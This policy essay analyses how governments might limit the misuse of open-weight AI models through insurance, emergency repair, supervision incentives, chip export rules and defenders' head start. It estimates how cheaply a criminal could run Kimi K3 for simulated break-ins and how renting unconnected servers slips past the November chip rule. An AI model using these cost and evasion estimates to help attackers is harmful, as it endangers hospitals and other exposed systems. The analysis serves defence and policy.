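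Terrorism insurance is a closer precedent, because it protects possible victims without expecting the attackers to pay. It also shows where a government can act somewhat like a lender of last resort. Trout and colleagues put the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and destroyed property account for only $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened people changing their behaviour, and insurers added to the losses by withdrawing terrorism cover. Airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements, so planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. A federal guarantee later gave insurers enough confidence to return.

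A serious AI-assisted attack could lead to a similar withdrawal of insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused such a slowdown. That figure comes from a hypothetical scenario, and many of the report's contributors work in or with the insurance industry, which would gain from the recommended measures. But the mechanism is plausible, and a government could relieve the resulting shortage of insurance. A guarantee could keep hospitals insured and businesses open after an attack, though the attackers would still have the model.

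### Emergency repair

Technical help can restore more than insurance can because it gets damaged systems working again. Mehta proposes a government clearing house that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and security failures and send them to standing groups of defenders. Separate groups would handle hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each would have plans ready in advance, so that nobody would have to decide during an emergency who was responsible.

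Mehta designed this system, like the rest of his proposal, for systems inside AI laboratories, so responses such as cutting off a model's network access won't work on a leaked copy. Defenders can still isolate a victim's network and warn other organisations about the flaw the attacker used. Mehta presents the system as a voluntary pilot, and the two US agencies he would put in charge have no power to require reports or enforce a response.

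Software repairs do have one advantage that resembles a central bank's. Once someone has written and tested a repair, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, just as anyone can copy a published model. But time is short for finding the flaw, testing the repair and installing it. A central bank could lend to 100 banks in an afternoon, but suppose that response teams can restore only ten hospitals a week. They can keep up if attackers hit five a week. If a shared flaw disables 100 at once, the last will wait ten weeks, even if engineers write the repair on the first day.

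More AI could speed up software repairs, since models can help find flaws and write fixes, and developers can give defenders early access. But most of the work in an old hospital may be replacing machines that nobody can safely update. Biological defence is even slower because manufacturers must produce and distribute every dose of a vaccine. Governments can prepare by training people and storing supplies, but these reserves can run out, unlike a central bank's supply of its own currency.

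### Rescuing an AI company

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could support investment in AI infrastructure. After a public outcry she withdrew the remark, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. A few weeks later he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* interprets these statements as early preparation for a request for public money.

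Matthew Scherer, who wrote that report, argues that AI companies are neither vital to the economy nor strategically important, and that their collapse would not spread through the financial system as a bank's would. He also argues that bailouts encourage more risk-taking and weaken trust in democratic institutions, and that other policies could better address the effects of a crash.

The claim about strategic importance is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to restrict Fable 5 as a sensitive export. The claim about contagion is stronger, since an AI company has no depositors to demand their money all at once. But the same report says that AI companies are borrowing heavily, partly from shadow lenders, and that eight American technology companies make up 36 percent of the S&P 500. A crash could therefore do a lot of damage. If it threatened sound lenders, a central bank could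 lend to them without rescuing the AI companies that owed them money.

A rescue would let a company keep running its hosted models and employing the staff who watch for misuse. It might also keep the company's weights from being sold to a careless buyer in a bankruptcy, although a plan for shutting the company down safely could do this with less public money. But a rescue would not bring back weights that had already leaked, and saving Anthropic would not make it harder for someone to use K3.

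### What could bring AI developers inside?

Banks accept supervision partly because they get something in return. In 2008, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley got more secure access to central bank loans. This benefit lasts because a bank always needs customers to believe that it can obtain cash. A government that wanted AI developers to accept supervision voluntarily would need to offer something similarly useful.

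The most developed proposal is to offer AI companies legal protection. Thomas discusses a California bill, SB 813, which was still pending in April 2026. Under it, private organisations licensed by a state commission would check AI companies and could give those that passed the check some protection from lawsuits. However, this protection is valuable only to companies that expect to lose lawsuits.

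Suppose a model is likely to cause $1 billion of harm a year, and joining the scheme costs its developer $50 million. A developer that would otherwise pay for 20 percent of the harm avoids up to $200 million in liability by joining. If it would pay for only 1 percent, it avoids at most $10 million, so it stays out. Courts may struggle to reach foreign developers of open-weight models, so their share is probably the lowest. A legal shield would therefore attract the companies that are easiest to regulate anyway. It would also reduce their incentive to prevent harm, unless the checks were good enough to compensate.

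Computing power would be a stronger incentive for a company such as Moonshot, which depends on computing rented abroad. A government could allow access to restricted chips or data centres if the developer agreed to independent tests before each release. Developers need computing power repeatedly, as banks need central bank money, so a company that broke the agreement would risk losing the computing power for its next model. However, a government cannot create chips as a central bank creates money, and a developer with another supplier could refuse the offer. To make the offer, the United States would also have to give up some of the restrictions it uses to slow Chinese developers.

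Public contracts would matter mainly to companies that hope to sell to the government offering them. An American agency can require its suppliers to meet a safety standard, and Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in this way. But Moonshot has little prospect of selling K3 to the US government, so such a requirement would not change its plans. Chinese agencies could use their own contracts for the same purpose.

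Trout and colleagues also think a government could offer a guarantee against catastrophic losses in exchange for better security, more openness and regular payments from the industry. The government could also run classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private insurer could do, and share summaries of the results. This exchange is the closest AI equivalent of the bargain with banks, but it depends on developers expecting to pay for a catastrophe if they have no guarantee.

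Thomas doubts that a voluntary bargain can work, because companies that stay outside can release models sooner and take customers from those that joined. He prefers compulsory membership of an industry body under government supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 American securities firms. Those firms must join to trade securities legally. Congress could require the leading American laboratories to join an AI body, which would prevent them from undercutting one another on safety. Congress would have no such power over a foreign developer that releases its weights publicly, or over someone who already has a copy.

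### Does the lack of a rescuer make developers more careful?

Protection against losses can make people take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Before 2007, conduits borrowed cheaply because banks guaranteed their commercial paper, and lenders trusted the banks partly because they had central bank support. The rescue of money market funds in 2008 gave investors a reason to expect another, which came in 2020. If no comparable rescue is possible after an open-weight model is released, the moral hazard that helped shadow banking grow should be missing.

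How much this matters depends on who would bear the loss without a rescue. A firm that pays a share s of the harm H has a financial reason to prevent only s × H, and a rescue that covers a part g of its bill reduces this to

s × (1 − g) × H

The table applies this to $100 of harm, using invented shares and a rescue that covers half the firm's bill.

| | Share the firm would have to pay | Its cost with a rescue | Its cost without one |
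|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that guaranteed a conduit | 100% | $50 | $100 |
| Developer that publishes weights | 2% | $1 | $2 |

Ending the rescue doubles the cost to the bank and to the developer, but it gives only the bank much more reason to be careful, because other people still bear $98 of the harm the developer causes. The lack of a lender of last resort therefore does little to make open-weight developers more careful.

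Even companies that might have to pay could respond weakly to the threat of liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that Microsoft and Alphabet could easily survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover, but that several start-ups probably could not. Some of his figures are already out of date. He values Anthropic at about $60 billion, while the Open Markets Institute later gives $380 billion.

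But he thinks competition is a bigger problem than bankruptcy. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they are more worried about falling behind their competitors. A faster release may win many more customers than preventing a rare disaster would. The thought experiment is only an appeal to intuition, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on it.

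Governments may also create moral hazard without promising anything. After a disaster they will probably send emergency teams and help the victims, and Trout points out that this can relieve the company responsible of costs it should have paid. He found limited evidence of such relief after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when the companies relied on government help in the emergency but seem to have repaid much of the cost. Recovering the money would be harder after an attack that nobody could trace to a particular model.

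Fear for their industry's reputation could make companies more careful where lawsuits do not. American nuclear operators had been liable for part of one another's losses since 1975, but they set up a strong system of joint inspections only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 turned the public against nuclear power. Leading AI companies might act sooner if they expected a similar reaction. But they could not make an outsider take the same care, even though an attack using its model might bring stricter rules for everyone.

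The lack of a rescuer probably has more effect on possible victims, who bear most of the loss. A hospital that expects no help has a stronger reason to replace old software and back up its records, and a government guarantee could weaken that reason. Trout and colleagues report evidence that federal support for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, created moral hazard. But some hospitals may be unable to afford better defences, and refusing to help them after an attack would not make the developer any more careful.

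## What can still be controlled after a model has been copied?

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one takes expensive chips for as long as people use it. A conduit similarly depended on outsiders, because it had to sell new commercial paper every few weeks to keep funding its loans. A government that cannot recall published weights may therefore still be able to limit their use. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the chips and the companies that run models for other people.

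### What it takes to run Kimi K3

*Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, gives K3's download size as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a single 2-terabyte drive and transfers in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

Running K3 at a useful speed is much harder, because the chips need to hold all of its weights in fast memory. The Nvidia H100, a common chip in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of it. The number of H100s needed for the weights alone is

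1,560 / 80 = 19.5

which means at least 20. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers. Their 24 chips leave 360 gigabytes for the conversations. Someone willing to wait can keep part of the model in cheaper, slower memory and manage with fewer chips.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the three servers cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. Few hobbyists could pay that, but a criminal group might not need a year. In the British and American tests, K3 completed a simulated break-in once in ten attempts. If each attempt took ten hours, the group would spend $720 per attempt and about $7,200 per success, at least against a network as poorly defended as the simulated one. Running several attempts at once on the same chips would lower the cost.

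Running costs matter far more to anyone serving the public. Moonshot had so little computing power that it paused new sign-ups in the rush after K3's launch, according to Webster and Xu. A company in that position is a little like a conduit that cannot sell its next batch of commercial paper. But the conduit's lenders could force it to give up its loans, whereas someone who loses access to rented chips keeps the weights and can run them on another machine, and someone who owns the chips doesn't need a rental provider.

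### Who needs a licence under the November chip rule

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, while data centres there sold the computing power to Chinese customers. In 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls, had restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, but had not said clearly whether this covered rented computing.

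A new rule now explicitly covers remote access to GPUs. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments and decides whether to change it.

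The main requirement is that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, must have a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea or one of 18 other countries. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

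BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. The new rule addresses this by regulating how chips are used after export. If a data centre abroad starts using its existing chips to serve restricted companies above the limit, the change counts as a new transfer and the operator needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

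A Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by renting computing power through a partner. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule covers computing power that someone else uses to train or supply models for a restricted company. Suppliers have to ask how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that if the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

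Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.) BIS will decide these requests case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

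The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer power over rented computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A data centre that challenged the rule could use this history to argue that BIS needed Congress to act first.

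### Thirty-seven copies under the limit

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a chip, this measure multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a lower figure of about 330 for Nvidia's more advanced chips, because each performs more computation.

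At 20 chips per copy, 750 H100s could hold the weights of 37 copies of K3. The table applies the same calculation to Moonshot's later model, K3.1 Pro, and to a hypothetical 100-gigabyte model.

| Model | Size of weights | H100s needed to hold them | Copies that 750 H100s could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 20 | 37 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, uncompressed | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 10 |
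| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 41 |
| Imaginary smaller model | 0.1 terabytes | 2 | 375 |

If each copy of K3 uses three full servers, the number of copies falls from 37 to 31. With 750 H200s, it rises to 62. An H200 has the same processing score as an H100 but more memory (141 gigabytes), so twelve can hold a copy. BIS chose to measure processing performance, but the number of copies depends mostly on memory.

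The same 750 chips would be far too few to train a leading model quickly. The largest Chinese training runs by October 2026 had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. A run of that size would take just over two years on 750 H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for training. Lower-precision arithmetic might halve the time, but a developer would still be far behind by the end. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. The limit is still high for a company that only wants to use K3 rather than train a model.

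Dividing the work between sites is also easier for users than for developers. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together or have very fast connections. Separate copies of K3 don't need to communicate. A company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and run 350 copies, without any data centre reaching the limit. BIS can require a licence in a particular case by writing to the company, but it would first have to notice the arrangement.

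The rule may therefore affect K3's successors more than K3, because slowing training does not affect copies that people already have. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on rented computing would greatly affect the long first stage of training, when a model acquires its basic abilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks the effect will vary by developer, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

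BIS could lower the limit, but it would have to be about 38 times lower to stop even one copy of K3. Data centres would then have to investigate everyone who rents three servers, including universities and small companies. They would also have to ask different questions, because the present checks concern where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. A criminal group with no connection to a restricted country could pass them however many chips it rented.

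### Hosting companies and Moonshot's licence

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't run it themselves. They buy access from a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a popular service that directs requests to different models. The figure shows how much use passes through companies that a government can find, though it doesn't include people who run their own copies or buy directly from a developer.

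Moonshot has made K3's hosts easier to regulate, probably without intending to. K3's licence requires hosts with more than $20 million in revenue to have an agreement with Moonshot. Webster and Xu call this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company that runs K3 only for its own purposes can still do so for free.

The agreement matters because American law gives the government more power over business deals than over information. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Webster and Xu cite, thinks courts might treat the download of open weights as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much harder to describe that way. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries and could try to use it against the hosting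 agreements.

But this opportunity depends on Moonshot's choice of licence, which other developers need not copy. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access without asking the developer. If the United States used K3's licence to block American hosts of K3, other Chinese developers would have a good reason to choose the MIT licence instead. This is Goodhart's boundary problem again, except that the developer escapes by choosing a different licence rather than moving its business. American customers could also turn to hosts in countries that still allowed agreements with Moonshot.

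A government could instead let hosts offer K3 and require them to watch for misuse. A host can keep records and refuse dangerous requests, much as Anthropic does with Claude. That would restore some protection for people who use K3 through a host. But a criminal who knew about the monitoring could rent bare servers and run a private copy. The company renting them out would normally see that the chips were busy but not what the model was writing.

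Download sites offer less control. Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. An order to remove them would make them harder to find, but people who already have the files could post them elsewhere, as happened with LLaMA and WizardLM-2. An order would also raise the free-speech questions that Vagle discusses. Removal would work best in the first few hours after a release, when officials would know least about the model.

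### Purchasing bans and sanctions

Governments have the clearest authority over what they buy and use themselves. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, mainly because of worries about sending data to China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists purchasing bans among the measures the United States has preferred to a general prohibition. These bans protect public agencies from a model they distrust and may persuade some contractors to avoid it, but they don't make the model less useful to a criminal.

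The United States has threatened stronger measures but not imposed them. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive specified American technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3's launch in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation (Trivium China Podcast, *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*). Zhou found that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List because of distillation.

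Adding a developer to the US Entity List would do little about existing copies of its models. The listing restricts what others may send to the developer, but doesn't restrict what they may download from it. Z.AI has kept publishing models since it was listed in January 2025, when the US government accused it of helping China's military. It released GLM-5.2 about 17 months after being listed, and US government testers considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

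Financial sanctions would do more, because they can bar Americans from doing any business with a company. Large American hosts would have to end their agreements with Moonshot, and that risk may already deter some from signing one. It is less clear whether sanctions would also make it illegal to run a free copy of K3, for the reasons Harrell gives.

Purchasing bans appear to be the only one of these controls that American governments have used directly against Chinese open-weight models. The June export order concerned Fable 5, a hosted model. The November rule applies to chips, whatever model they run. It also repealed an earlier American control on exporting model weights, which exempted published weights and which the government had never enforced. China could restrict what its own developers release next. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets China's draft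 export controls as a warning that it has this power, though they would exempt weights that are already public.

### Cheaper models and other chips

The number of chips needed for a given ability is likely to fall. Compression stores each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the number of H100s needed to run K3.1 Pro from 70 to 18. Newer chips also have more memory and work faster, so the same model becomes cheaper to run each year even if nobody changes it.

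Smaller models can keep much of a larger one's ability. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line, beat the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. This is one company's test of one skill, but it suggests that a model's size is a poor predictor of how dangerous it is. People can also use K3 to train smaller models of their own, and having the weights lets them train on its full word probabilities rather than its text alone. No developer can detect or block this kind of distillation.

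Restricted users have other sources of chips, too. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has several large computing clusters built with smuggled hardware, including recent Nvidia chips. Industry insiders told the paper that these fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training, but even a small part of one cluster could run K3. Some purchases are legal, since BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of H200 sales to China. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, which American suppliers do not control.

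Chinese companies are also looking for ways to rent computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China. The insiders considered this risky and doubted that anyone could find enough in one place to train a new model, but finding three servers would be much easier.

The next table compares how the main controls would affect different users of K3. The middle column assumes sanctions that the United States had threatened but not imposed by mid-October.

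| User | November chip rule | Sanctions on Moonshot | Public purchasing ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s from one data centre in Malaysia | Data centre needs a licence | Little effect | No effect |
| Large American company selling access to K3 | Usually no effect | Would have to stop | Loses public customers |
| American public agency | No effect | Loses access through American hosts | Cannot use K3 |
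| American hospital running its own copy | No effect | Unclear | Usually no effect |
| Criminal group renting 24 H100s under a false name | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Company in China running K3 on Huawei chips | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The controls work best on large and commercial users, who need many chips, sign contracts and have business to lose. Private users with modest needs mostly escape them, especially if they own their chips or live where no government enforces the rules. Bank regulators could often leave small firms alone because a small lender's failure rarely damages the whole system, but a single copy of an AI model can be dangerous, depending on what its user wants to do. A fraud ring that wants to hold a million convincing phone conversations a day needs a lot of computing power and may have to buy it from a company that checks its customers.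 Someone who wants help with one break-in may need only a few hours on three rented servers.

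## How much protection does a head start give?

Governments can do little about a criminal who needs only three rented servers, so much of the protection depends on what defenders do before a model's weights are public. A new capability usually exists only in hosted models for some months. If software companies, hospitals and governments use those months well, the capability may do far less damage once models with public weights have it.

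### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that such models could cause a catastrophe, but she thinks an indefinite ban would fail because any fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year.

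She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controlling real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can watch.

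Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread while the leading developers stay ahead. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing for training:

p = f(i)

Better chips and training methods raise f over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). Training a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach higher levels than before (the "performance effect").

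Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching a given result about every six and a half months. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 million in a year and $2 million in three years. The rate may be different for language models, but their costs are probably falling too.

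This pattern helps defenders because dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the models of a few large companies. Those companies can warn others, and their models can help repair software before weaker models are able to attack it. However, the leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve them almost no further.

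*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Much of this work needs no AI. Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack and stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic, among other measures. She would also lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. A good forecast lets defenders start before the capability exists, without restricting anyone.

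### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared the models on an index that combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

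The index is uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated it many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the older leader's.

The true gap may be larger still. Leading companies hold back some of their strongest models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. For example, in US government tests reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on a public programming test and GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent. On a private one that CAISI wrote itself, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent.

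The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

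| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of two open models | 4 to 7 months |
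| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which also names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking at that time. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its own figures suggest that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't confirm this, but the two organizations' methods differ too much for their figures to show a trend together. About half a year is a reasonable summary of the gap in hacking.

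The Decoder reports that the security firm Lyptus Research found a similar gap of 5.7 months. Lyptus measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and it also found that the length of task leading models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open-weight models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best hosted ones can.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

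Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best available test of what defenders do with a head start. Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen hacking tests and judged the model a major advance at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reasoned that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

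About 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Within a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most of these flaws remain private, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

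Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the clearest public record. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this partly to the new model and partly to better ways of directing AI models and filtering out their false alarms, which other defenders could use with public models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

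The open-source projects that Anthropic scanned had a much harder time. Many of them rely on volunteers, although companies everywhere use their code. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. By late May, security experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers, who had repaired 75. Some volunteers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

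Anthropic also publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. The May totals appear on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the November totals appear in Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects told of flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

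Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 repairs a week. At that pace, clearing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported any more. The true position is probably better, because some volunteers make repairs without announcing them and may fix the most dangerous flaws first. The November figures also cover everything found by Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview.

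Some security experts doubt the findings. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without releasing the details. The security company VulnCheck questioned the severity ratings, which Claude had assigned, and pointed out that a reported flaw may be an ordinary bug or sit in code that no attacker can reach. If many of the unrepaired flaws are harmless, both the backlog and the achievement of finding them matter less.

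Companies that repaired their own software moved faster, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had staff assigned to the work and did not have to report flaws to someone outside the company and wait for a reply. Access to the strongest model was therefore less of a constraint than the number of people who could check and install repairs.

### When the open-weight models arrived

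GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview. When CAISI tested how well the models could build attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to give selected security companies early access and to strengthen its safeguards. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at finding known flaws but trailed both at building attacks.

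Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 in late August was about as capable as hosted models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November and did much better than GLM-5.3 on Moonshot's own hacking test. Without an independent comparison, it is unclear whether any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by then. But seven months after the restricted release began, highly capable open models were available, and Anthropic knew of fixes for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

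Even a repair can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic warns that AI models can now use a released repair to build an attack on people who haven't yet installed it. For Firefox, the risk starts slightly earlier, because Mozilla publishes code changes before users receive them in an update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such changes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla can shorten the delay, but an organisation that installs updates twice a year remains exposed for months.

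The head start is still useful despite the backlog. Firefox users are safer from the flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, as are the customers of any Glasswing partner that repaired its products in time. A software developer who writes as jyn credits Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, with a lot of good, but warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 continuously and use it for attacks.

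### Browsers, hospitals and vaccines

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people can repair what the new capability threatens. If half the remaining exposed systems get repaired every T months, and the head start lasts h months, the share still exposed when the capability leaks is

(1/2)^(h/T)

The repair times in the table are invented.

| Half the exposed systems are repaired every | 4-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
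|---|---|---|---|
| Month (browsers that update themselves) | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months (office networks) | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 years (hospital machines) | 93% | 89% | 79% |

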